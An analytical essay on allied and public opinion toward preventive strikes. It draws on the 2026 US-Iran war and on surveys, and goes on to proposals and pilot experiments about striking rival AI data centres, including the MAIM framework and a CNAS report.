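Before the war with Iran, Trump asked to use British bases and the British government refused. On the day of the first strikes, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the country that Britain had played no role in them (Starmer, *PM statement on Iran*, 2026). The next day, after Iran had begun to retaliate across the region, he agreed to let the United States use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers (UK government, *PM statement on Iran*, 2026). The legal basis was the collective self-defence of allies under Iranian attack and the protection of British lives.

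Iran fired on Gulf states that had played no part in the first strikes. The argument that those states had a right to defend themselves and to ask for help let Britain assist the American campaign without endorsing the decision to start it. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer told Parliament that Britain had not joined the American offensive operations.

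Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether defensive and offensive missions can be kept apart in a theatre of war. A launcher that can hit Qatar can probably also hit American forces, so destroying it both protects Qatar and helps the rest of the bombing campaign. On 20 March, the UK government extended its permission for US operations from British bases to cover strikes on missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz (House of Commons Library, *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*). Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the bases open on the same terms (The Jerusalem Post, *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*).

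The British public disliked Starmer's policy, though calling it defensive may have softened the opposition. In late February, YouGov found 58% against letting the United States launch strikes on Iran from Royal Air Force bases. When the question specified that only missile sites would be targets, 49% to 50% were opposed, but the war had begun between the two polls, so the restriction may not explain the lower figure. When asked separately about Britain's role, 46% said it should be purely defensive, such as shooting down drones. Another 26% would also attack military targets that had launched strikes on civilians or British forces, and 8% would join the American and Israeli campaign. Starmer's policy was closest to the retaliatory option, so it went further than the largest group wanted.

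Spain refused altogether. Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares said the United States could not use the jointly operated bases in southern Spain for any strikes not covered by the UN Charter (OPB, *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026)). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez later told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with "this illegal war", including those of refuelling aircraft (The Aviationist (2026)). Trump responded by threatening to cut off all trade with Spain. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that NATO was not a good arrangement if allies denied the United States basing rights when it needed them, and said Washington would have to re-examine it (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

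Spain's refusal inconvenienced the United States but did not stop the strikes. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) used flight-tracking data to show that fifteen American aircraft had left the two Spanish bases by 2 March and that at least seven had landed at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. One ally's refusal has little military effect if another nearby ally accepts the aircraft. It could matter far more if the target were within reach of only one or two allied bases.

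Germany's government was much more accommodating than Spain's. During Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. In March 2026 he said that it was not the moment to lecture allies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Europe's Disjointed Response to the U.S.-Israeli War With Iran*, and stayed quiet at the White House while Trump criticised other European leaders. Chatham House's *Sánchez's principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz's silence* (2026) argued that Europe should have shown solidarity with Spain. Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, called the strikes inconsistent with international law.

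On 1 March, France, Germany and Britain agreed on a joint position that Maślanka (2026), in *The E3 and the EU in response to the attack on Iran*, describes as a reluctant alignment with the United States. They had declined to join the first strikes, but condemned Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states and reserved the right to act against missile launchers and drone sites. British and French aircraft were already helping to intercept drones.

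Public opinion explains little of the difference between these governments. Approval of Trump's handling of Iran was slightly lower in Germany than in Spain, yet the Spanish government called the war illegal and the German government would not criticise it. Spain's refusal did match most Spaniards' view of the war. German and British leaders seem to have given more weight to their relations with Washington, as the governments that sent troops to Iraq had done. Opposition at home may still have limited what they offered, since none of the three largest European powers joined the opening attack.

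### When the retaliation came

Allies that had bases soon became targets, whether or not they lent them. Turse (2026) reports in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* that Iran attacked more than 15 bases across the Middle East. In March, a drone damaged the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus, and Iran also targeted the joint British and American base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that any base used to launch attacks on Iran was a legitimate target.

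By autumn, British police had arrested six people over a suspected attack on Fairford, an air base in western England that American bombers had been using. Burnham said there were strong indications that Iran had played a role. Days later, the Pentagon sent twelve B-1 bombers home from the base. American officials said they had feared an attack with several drones.

These events are the clearest case of an ally suffering harm because of another country's strike. Britain still did not withdraw its permission, and the government extended it in the same month as the attack on Akrotiri. The United States, not Britain, moved the bombers in October, because it feared for their safety. British ministers may have reasoned that closing the bases under threat would invite more threats, or that Iran would treat Britain as an enemy either way.

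The war affected most allied citizens through higher energy prices. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) used interview dates in the 36-country survey to track how opinion changed during the war. South Korea gets much of its energy through the Strait of Hormuz, and its prices rose sharply. People interviewed there later in the spring had a worse opinion of both their economy and the United States than those interviewed earlier. Views of the United States also fell significantly in Italy, Greece, Sweden, Thailand and several other countries, after controlling for age, gender, education and, where measured, ideology.

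Views of the United States did not change significantly in Spain and Germany, perhaps because they were already so poor. The analysis also can't separate the effect of energy prices from that of other events in those weeks, such as reports of civilian deaths. But it suggests that an ally's opinion of the striking country can worsen during the war, even if no missile lands on the ally's territory.

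### What allied approval is worth to the country that strikes

Allied governments can also influence support inside the country that strikes. In a 2004 Chicago Council on Foreign Relations survey, 74% of Americans said the United States would need the approval of most of its allies before using force to destroy North Korea's nuclear capability, while 68% said it would need the approval of the UN Security Council.

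Fewer people, apparently 58%, thought the United States needed South Korea's approval, although South Korea would have been in the most danger. Foreign policy leaders, by contrast, most often said South Korea's approval was necessary (73%), followed by that of most allies (70%) and the Security Council (64%). Leaders were probably more aware that Seoul would be an early target in a war. The public seems to have cared more about how many countries agreed than about which country would suffer if the strike went wrong. Some people may also have feared giving a single government a veto over American security.

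Experiments on American opinion support the idea that it matters how many countries, and which ones, endorse or oppose a use of force. Chu found this with NATO's endorsement, and Mikulaschek with the objections of three small countries. Neither tested a preventive strike, and allies' objections to one might matter less if voters think the allies are avoiding a danger that the United States has to face.

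The 2026 war was a poor test of whether allies' views sway Americans, because the allies sent mixed signals. Americans who opposed the war could cite Spain's opposition, while supporters could note that Britain, France and Germany had condemned Iran's retaliation and offered some help against its missiles. Many people also never learn what allies think, or get it wrong, as many Americans did over Iraq in 2003. Voters are more likely to notice an ally's refusal that grounds aircraft or provokes a public quarrel with the president than a critical statement, but those who trust the president may blame the ally.

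### Which explanation fits best

Differences between publics in 2026 follow trust in the American president more closely than anything else in these surveys. Across the 35 places other than Israel in the survey by Wike and colleagues, the correlation between confidence in Trump and approval of his handling of Iran is about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Approval outside Israel was highest in Kenya and Nigeria, at 51%. Neither country is an obvious target for an Iranian bomb, but more than 60% of people in each had confidence in Trump. Of the ten European countries, Hungary had the most confidence in Trump and the highest approval of his handling of Iran, at 33%.

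Part of that correlation comes from the question, which named Trump and so led people to answer based on their opinion of him. The war could also have reduced confidence in him, though Pew Research Center found only slight declines as the survey went on. Trust also does not always produce approval, as in the Philippines, where 68% had confidence in Trump but only 36% approved of his handling of Iran.

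A shared threat can increase support, as Israel shows. Based on the pattern in the other 35 places, Israelis' confidence in Trump predicted approval of about 42%. The actual figure was 73%, and fear of Iran is the most likely reason for the difference. A weaker form of the same effect may explain why Germans objected less to the attack on Iran than to the American attack on Venezuela. In early March, the regular Deutschlandtrend poll of 1,317 voters found that six in ten Germans considered the attack on Iran unjustified, as DW reports, while 72% had rejected the attack on Venezuela two months earlier. Trump was responsible for both, so distrust of him cannot explain the difference. Germans had more reason to fear Iran than Venezuela, although more sympathy for Israel or a stronger dislike of Iran's rulers may also have contributed.

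That explanation doesn't fully account for the European polls of 2008, in which many people who expected Iran to threaten Europe still wanted to rule out force. A majority seems to support force only when people consider the threat close and severe, as Israeli Jews did, and believe that nothing else will remove it.

Exposure to retaliation has no consistent effect across countries. Israelis were among the most exposed people in the war and the most supportive of it, while Italians and Spaniards were much safer and strongly opposed. Exposure probably matters most to people who think they would be safer if nobody attacked. Many South Koreans may think this about North Korea, because its existing weapons have not led to a new war and a strike might. Israelis who expect an eventual Iranian attack have less to lose by provoking Iran now.

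Legality explains how governments behaved better than it explains what their citizens thought. About the 2003 Iraq war, 80% of Germans said it was unjustified, but that war and the attacks on Venezuela and Iran all lacked Security Council authorisation, so the law cannot explain why public opinion differed between them. Governments used the law to limit their involvement. Spain cited the UN Charter to refuse the use of its bases, and Britain cited the right of self-defence to open its own for some missions and keep out of others. The law gave both governments a reason they could defend in parliament and in Washington, but it did not determine either choice, because Britain could lawfully have refused too.

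None of these polls shows how allies would respond to a preventive strike ordered by an American president they trusted. Western Europeans had little confidence in Trump in 2026, about the same as or only somewhat more than they had in George W. Bush at the end of his presidency. Barack Obama was far more popular there, but he did not order strikes on Iran.

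## What is known about support for strikes on AI facilities

Polls on striking first have nearly always concerned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2025, several American writers on strategy have discussed attacking the data centres where a rival country develops its most advanced AI. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across many tasks, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed it. A government that expected a rival to get such a system first might fear that it could never catch up.

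Very little is known about what the public would think of a strike on AI facilities. The only direct data seem to come from two pilot experiments by one researcher, in which at most about 60 people said whether they would order one. Larger polls have covered the related topics of AI weapons, rivalry with China and fear of AI, but they don't measure support for such strikes.

### What strategists have proposed

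In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described a regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises it as follows. Great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will use force to prevent it. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres or even bomb the computers and their power supply. Each government would expect this response and so would not try to take sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

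They call this "preventive sabotage" and also present it as deterrence, a label that may or may not persuade people. By Levy's definition, such an attack would be preventive, like Israel's raid on Osirak. But the terms are already being used loosely. An article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a policy of making sure nobody can build AGI as "military preemption" (CNAS, 2025).

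A strike on a data centre could also be meant to enforce an international agreement rather than to win an AI race. In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models and wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. Many countries would presumably have agreed to the rule that such a strike enforced. Since Americans are more willing to support force when other governments endorse it, a poll about enforcing a treaty could easily find more support than one about stopping China from getting ahead.

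Political scientists often explain preventive war as a problem of trust. A country about to become much stronger can promise not to abuse its new power, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the conditions that make such a war more or less likely and applied it to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

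Burdette and Demelash suggest that a country is more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One reason may be that a country with AGI would expect to win more easily, whereas a country without it would be attacking an opponent it already feared. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the discussion of public opinion has concentrated on the less likely case, because both MAIM and the scenario in the pilot experiments are about stopping a monopoly. A president who wanted to bomb other countries' data centres to protect an American monopoly would have a weaker claim to be acting out of fear. That might reduce public support, since perceived threat was one of the main reasons people in Tomz and Weeks's experiment gave more support to striking autocracies.

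There are also ways to make a race less dangerous without striking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, so that it doesn't have to win the race or slow it down. Mentioning such an alternative in a survey could greatly affect support for strikes, as it did in 2012 when a poll about attacking Iran offered the option of waiting for sanctions to work.

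### What the CNAS report recommends, and what the press reported

The proposal that has attracted the most attention comes from *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026 and written by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how it might act to keep China from developing AGI. Its eight other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

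Many headlines described something more drastic than the report's executive summary and introduction, which do not mention bombing. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The headline of WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) describes a "mad proposal" for the United States to bomb China's data centres.

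A press account by Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, reports that Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. If these quotations are accurate, Stokes warned about bombing but thought the government should think it through in advance. That goes further than the executive summary, but it is not a recommendation to bomb.

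Stokes himself added to the impression that he wanted more than an exercise. At an online event on 3 September, he said US agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* ("Extremely Reckless", 2026). The article says the options he listed include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

Two points in the report would make a strike harder to justify to the public. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, since the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. He also says that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. If so, even specialists could not easily check a president's claim that China was days away from AGI. Many Americans rejected a claim of imminence about Iran, even though inspectors and journalists had followed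 its nuclear programme for two decades.

The reactions in the press came from a handful of critics, so they don't show how most people in any country would respond. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future, and warned of war between two nuclear powers. WinFuture reports that Chinese state media equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism.

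RAND already runs exercises similar to the one Stokes wants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants respond to an AI crisis with the help of a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. These exercises can show how people with policy experience reason under pressure. But foreign policy leaders and the public gave noticeably different answers about preventive force in 2004, so the participants' choices are a poor substitute for a poll of the public. The same is true of the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which asked more than 100 national security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of deploying advanced AI.

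### The first pilot: 8 of about 21

The two pilots tested whether thinking about a crisis makes people more hopeful about cooperation between the United States and China. The 42 participants in the first pilot came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a common subject. All estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation, such as mutual inspections of AI laboratories. About half, chosen at random, first read a story in which they were the US president and had to decide whether to attack China.

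In the story, a Chinese AI system is "rapidly and recursively improving itself", and China plans to put it in charge of the country's systems, including the military, within days or weeks. Intelligence strongly indicates that China is deliberately hiding its actions and delaying an international response, and the president cannot expect more reliable intelligence before having to decide. The national security team considers this "a plausible existential threat" and unanimously recommends "an immediate military strike using all available capabilities".

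Of those who read the story, 38% authorised the strike, which would be 8 people out of 21. The 95% confidence interval is 18% to 62%, using an exact calculation because the usual margin-of-error formula is less reliable for so small a group. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a large majority against a strike to a clear majority for one. Support fell within the same range for every version of the 2019 story about North Korea.

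That range accounts only for chance in who ended up in the group. Readers of a forum about AI risk are not typical Americans, and many may not be American. They have probably thought more than most people about self-improving AI, which could make the story more believable to them. They may also be more aware of what a war between nuclear powers would involve.

The experiment also had only one version of the strike question, and everyone who answered it had read the story first. The 38% therefore doesn't measure the story's effect on people's answers or show which of its details persuaded them. The experiment can show whether the story changed forecasts about cooperation, because people were randomly assigned to read it or not. Those who read it gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

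### How the story argues for a strike

Almost every detail in the story favours attacking. The deadline of days or weeks leaves no time for sanctions or talks. China's deception makes a peaceful explanation less likely, and the lack of further intelligence removes the usual reason to wait. Because the advice is unanimous, respondents can infer that everyone who knows the secret evidence agrees. In a real crisis, some officials would probably object, and some of their objections would leak.

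The story also omits most arguments against the strike. It does not mention that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, how many people would die, or how likely the strike is to work. Support for striking North Korea depended heavily on the stated odds of success, so respondents who assumed that this strike would succeed may have been much more willing to order it. The story does not offer a cyberattack alone as an option, although people in the experiment by Allison and colleagues chose cyberattacks more often than any other kind of attack.

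Some of the wording could have lowered support instead. "All available capabilities" might include nuclear weapons, and the story doesn't specify a target, so a respondent could have imagined anything from a raid on one data centre to an all-out war. Someone willing to destroy a few data centres might well refuse to authorise an all-out war. Respondents also had to decide whether to give the order themselves. In the Korean survey, more people approved of a strike by the president than preferred one, so approval of a strike that a real president had ordered might be higher than 38%.

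The strike in the story would be preventive, because the story does not describe either China or the AI as about to attack. It does not fit the category neatly, though, because China will soon hand its military over to an AI, which sets a short deadline for acting. Israel saw Osirak in much the same way. Many respondents may have treated the deadline as the date of an attack, but they were not asked what they expected to happen if they waited.

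### The second pilot: a wide gap between conservatives and liberals

In the second pilot, about 40 people in the United States took part in an experiment with a similar crisis. This time 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, which the researcher called preemptive. An equal mix of the two groups would produce 55% support, but that is a poor estimate of national support because it leaves out moderates and comes from a very small sample.

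If half of the participants read the story, and equal numbers of them were conservative and liberal, the percentages represent 9 of 10 conservatives and 2 of 10 liberals. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 55% to nearly 100% for conservatives and 3% to 56% for liberals. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the two groups in the study probably differed, but the true gap could be far smaller than 70 points.

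The gap resembles the partisan divide over Iran in 2026, but distrust of President Trump explains less of this one, because respondents played the role of president themselves. If the result holds in a larger sample, it would suggest that conservatives are more willing to strike China over AI regardless of who is in office. But respondents may have imagined the current administration's advisers, or answered as they thought someone on their political side should.

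Conservatives and liberals did not differ noticeably in their views on cooperation. In this experiment and a companion study of 39 people, respondents strongly agreed that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, averaging above 6 on a seven-point scale. They also tended to prefer a joint international project to a race. Reading about the crisis did not significantly change those views. Most of the conservatives who authorised a strike therefore probably also favoured cooperation in general, just as many Americans have endorsed a rule against preventive attacks and then made an exception for a particular country.

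Statements about sole control are easy to agree with because few people would want one country to control such a powerful technology. People can agree with them without being willing to share American technology with China or let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. Agreement with these statements is therefore no better a guide to policy than the finding that 72% would use troops to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons.

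Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty with a survey of ordinary size, about 1,000 respondents. They could compare support for a missile strike and a cyberattack on the same data centre, or test whether support falls when advisers disagree. The scenario that respondents read would need to name the target and state that China could retaliate.

### What larger polls measure instead

Americans are more willing to support AI weapons when other countries are developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other countries were developing such weapons first. These respondents supported matching a rival, which doesn't show that they would support attacking one. Someone who wants the United States to have its own AI weapons may think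 they would make an attack on China's data centres unnecessary.

Many people also support researching AI weapons but not deploying them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults in which 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment, while 21% favoured deployment. People this cautious about deploying their own country's weapons may be even more cautious about bombing another country's AI facilities, but the two choices are too different for the poll to show this.

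In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This does not necessarily mean they would support strikes, because the concern applies to American AI as well as Chinese. Bombing China's data centres would leave American companies free to continue, and someone who fears AI itself might prefer a treaty that binds both countries. The polls on Iran also showed that people can take a threat seriously and still oppose a strike.

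*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) also suggests that the effect of fearing AI is hard to predict. It reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive of these uses. People who saw it as risky were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to be less so. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also think their own armed forces need it. None of the six uses was an attack on an AI facility, and this correlation cannot show that fear causes support.

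Polls on China measure hostility to the likely target of a strike. In the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025), Americans named China as the greatest external threat, and nearly eight in ten thought it important for the US military to defend Taiwan against Chinese aggression. Support had also grown for a range of "preemptive and retaliatory measures". But those measures concerned Taiwan, which many Americans want to protect and against which China would be using or threatening force, whereas training an AI model is not an attack on anyone.

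Voters seem to care less about AI rivalry when competing strains resources at home. Power 107's *Poll* describes a June 2026 survey of registered voters in which 54% said that more data centres in the United States were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% thought that building them was important for national security and competing with China. The question was about construction near people's homes, not war, but voters who will not accept higher electricity bills to stay ahead of China may also be reluctant to risk Chinese retaliation for the same purpose.

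### The data centres that Iran attacked

The closest real precedent was an act of retaliation. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Revolutionary Guard launched drones at Amazon's data centres in the Gulf (The Intercept, 2026). The drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026), which calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centres in military history. The strikes caused fires, structural damage and power cuts at sites that served customers across the Middle East. The Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more targets run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

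Iran attacked data centres because they were valuable, closely associated with the United States and hard to defend, not to stop anyone from building AGI. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that operators had protected them against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Another attack also had to do with the war rather than AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, early in the war, forces struck a data centre that handled banking transactions, which sources described as the main means of paying the Revolutionary Guard.

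Iran also reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. This was ordinary deterrence, since the United States could avoid the attack by leaving the grid alone. Under MAIM, by contrast, the AI project itself would be the reason for an attack.

None of the polls on the Iran war discussed earlier asked about the strikes on data centres. Such a poll would have measured how people feel when an enemy hits their own country's companies during a war. It would provide little evidence of whether they would support striking first in peacetime, though it might show whether they regard a data centre as a civilian building or a legitimate military target. The same facility can process a bank's payments, store a hospital's records and run an AI model, and people who learned this might object to bombing it even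 if few workers would die.

The United States could also be a target of attacks on data centres. Balents points out that Northern Virginia has more than 300 of them, the densest concentration in the world, a short drive from the Pentagon. The United States was still ahead of China in AI when Stokes's report appeared, so under MAIM China would have the stronger motive for sabotage, as the country falling behind. The two pilots measured only whether people would attack, not whether Americans would accept a regime in which China could do the same to them.

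## Whether calling a strike deterrence would change the response

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, describes sabotaging a rival's AI project as deterrence. In a 2002 poll, Americans preferred deterrence to preemption by 66% to 25%. But respondents were choosing to threaten an enemy instead of attacking it. By the time a government bombs a data centre, any threat it made has failed, so the poll is weak evidence that people would support the bombing if the government called it deterrence.

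Specialists also use "deterrence" for nearly the opposite policy. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller considers how a country could deter attacks on its own AI projects by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring rivals so that they have less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to deter conflict over AI by making American systems more resilient. In their work, deterrence is meant to prevent a strike, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to carry one out. A voter who favours "deterrence" on AI could have either policy in mind.

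Calling a strike on a rival's data centre "deterrence" would not change its effect. The strike would delay the rival's project even without a warning, whereas nuclear retaliation cannot undo the attack that provoked it and so is useful mostly as a threat. By Levy's definition the strike would still be preventive, and "deterrence" would describe only the threat that came before it.

### Approving a threat and approving a strike

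Political scientists have studied public threats mainly through audience costs, the approval a leader loses at home by making a threat and then not carrying it out. James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994, arguing that a rival might believe a democratic leader's threat because the leader would lose approval by backing down.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within opinion surveys. Some respondents read that the president had stayed out of a foreign crisis, and others read that the president had threatened to use force and then backed down. Neither president used force, but respondents approved less of the one who had made the empty threat. This held across a wide range of conditions, and approval fell further when the president had escalated more before backing down.

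These results do not show that a threat makes people more willing to support the attack. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. An invented example, using the president's approval rating after each outcome, shows why that comparison matters.

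| | President made no threat | President threatened to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Does not strike | 50% | 35% |
| Strikes | 40% | 40% |

The audience cost here is 15 points, the difference between 50% and 35%. Approval of the strike is 40% with or without a threat, but the threat reverses the president's incentives. Compared with not striking, a strike lowers the president's approval by ten points if there was no threat and raises it by five if there was. A red line can therefore push a president into an unpopular strike.

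Trager and Vavreck used two large experiments to measure approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. Approval was highest when the other country gave in. People who approve of a threat may therefore be hoping that it will work. If a pollster asked whether the United States should threaten to destroy China's most advanced data centres, many of those who said yes might be imagining that China would give in.

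Others dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that the public disapproves of a president who threatens force and backs down both for being inconsistent and for having threatened force at all. People who object to the threat are unlikely to be pleased when the president carries it out, so the total audience cost overstates the pressure on the president to follow through.

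### What a public red line could add

A red line might nonetheless raise support for the strike that follows. Some people would want to protect the country's reputation for keeping its word. Others might think the target had brought the attack on itself by ignoring a clear warning. That would weaken one objection to preventive war that Silverstone describes, that it kills people who have done nothing yet. A government could also point to the moment when the rival crossed the line, which would give the public an event to react to.

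American leaders have sometimes hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2000 that if such an attack came anyway, the president would feel compelled to carry out the threat to protect a reputation for keeping commitments.

A later survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether the public would create that trap. All respondents read that North Korea had attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Before the attack, a fictional president had either made no threat, warned that "all military options will be on the table", or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. The president then responded with either a nuclear or a conventional attack.

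Presidents who responded with conventional weapons lost approval if they had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, but lost no detectable approval if they had made the vague threat. After the vague threat, respondents disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not. Neither threat made respondents more likely to prefer a nuclear attack themselves.

That last finding is the closest available test of whether a red line increases support for carrying out the threat, and it suggests that people judge the attack by its own costs. It is not conclusive, because with about 325 people reading each version of the threat, the experiment could have missed a rise of several points. The attack was also retaliation for hundreds of American deaths, and the alternative was a conventional attack, so no respondent had to choose between striking and doing nothing. A president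 who had threatened to bomb a data centre might well face that choice.

The Syrian crisis of 2013 is consistent with this. President Obama had publicly called the use of chemical weapons a red line a year earlier, yet most Americans did not support a strike after the Syrian government crossed it. Support might have been even lower without the red line.

People may be especially forgiving of a leader who backs down when the alternative is war with a nuclear power. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that President Trump would lose little by backing down from threats against North Korea, because large majorities of Americans would prefer to avoid a conflict, though it accepts that some people might still dislike the inconsistency. Other experiments have found no penalty for backing down from a military commitment when the crisis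 does not threaten the United States. Voters' reaction would therefore depend a lot on whether they believed a Chinese AI project was dangerous.

How specific the threat is also matters. The Okinawa experiment suggests that a president who has made only a vague threat can later choose a milder attack without losing approval, but it gives no evidence about a president who then does nothing. An explicit promise to destroy a particular facility would be harder to abandon. However, Mueller notes that a precise red line lets an opponent come close to it safely, and that leaders dislike giving up their freedom to decide later. If the strike is secret sabotage, the first step under MAIM, voters who never learn of it cannot credit the president with keeping a promise.

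For a threat to deter, the other side has to believe it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a threat against their own country. A fictional leader demanded that the United States leave a military base abroad and threatened to force it out, but then did nothing. Respondents expected this leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if the leader had made no threat. They also thought an attack more likely after a threat, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

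This experiment gives some reason to expect that Chinese citizens would take a public American threat seriously, although the respondents were American and Chinese leaders would make the decisions. It may be more informative about the reverse case, in which China publicly threatens American data centres. Many Americans would then probably think an attack had become more likely, and some might support striking first. Under MAIM both sides make such threats, so a policy meant to prevent attacks could also make each public more willing to attack.

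### Applying the evidence to a data centre

No published experiment has varied the features of a strike on an AI facility, so what follows is inference from research on other strikes.

The public would have no agreed sign that the danger was imminent. People can see troops massing at a border, and inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring progress towards AGI precisely. The lack of an agreed sign should lower support, since in 2004 most Americans would allow a country to start a war only if it was in imminent danger or had already been attacked. There is good evidence that support would fall but poor evidence of how much, because those surveys did not separate how soon an attack would come from how certain it was. A red line could provide a sign if it named something observable, such as the amount of computing power in one facility,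 but voters would still have to believe that crossing it was dangerous.

China's nuclear weapons should also lower support. In the same volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other, so an American president could not count on it to remove the risk of retaliation. Polls give mixed evidence on how much voters would care about that risk. Americans overwhelmingly rejected a preventive war with the Soviet Union in 1954, but in the 2019 survey on North Korea, support for a strike did not fall when respondents read that American cities could be hit. That hypothetical strike had a 90% chance of destroying the weapons that threatened those cities. Bombing a data centre would leave China's nuclear arsenal intact, so fear of retaliation should lower support more than it did in the Korean case.

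Few people work in a data centre, so a strike on one should be more acceptable than an attack that kills thousands. Allison and colleagues found that approval of a strike on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory fell as the expected number of deaths rose. The evidence that deaths from the strike itself reduce approval is fairly strong, but the experiment did not vary how many people would die if the conflict escalated. A war between the United States and China could kill far more people than the strike.

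A strike small enough to kill almost no one might also fail. Mueller observes that crippling America's extensive AI industry would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks", and the same may be true of China's. Survivors of a small attack could move the work to another site, especially if they had kept copies of the model. Better odds of success raise support, but a strike large enough to improve those odds would probably kill more people and would look more like the start of a war.

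A UN mandate is practically unattainable because China can veto any Security Council resolution. In 2004, American support for destroying North Korea's nuclear capability was 18 points lower without the Council's approval than with it. That figure may overstate the loss for an AI strike, since voters who know about the veto might not expect approval. Allied endorsement, which raised support in Chu's experiments, could partly replace a UN mandate. China's violation of a treaty it had signed limiting the most advanced AI could do the same, but no such treaty exists. Calling the strike deterrence would not solve the legal problem either, because the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as force itself.

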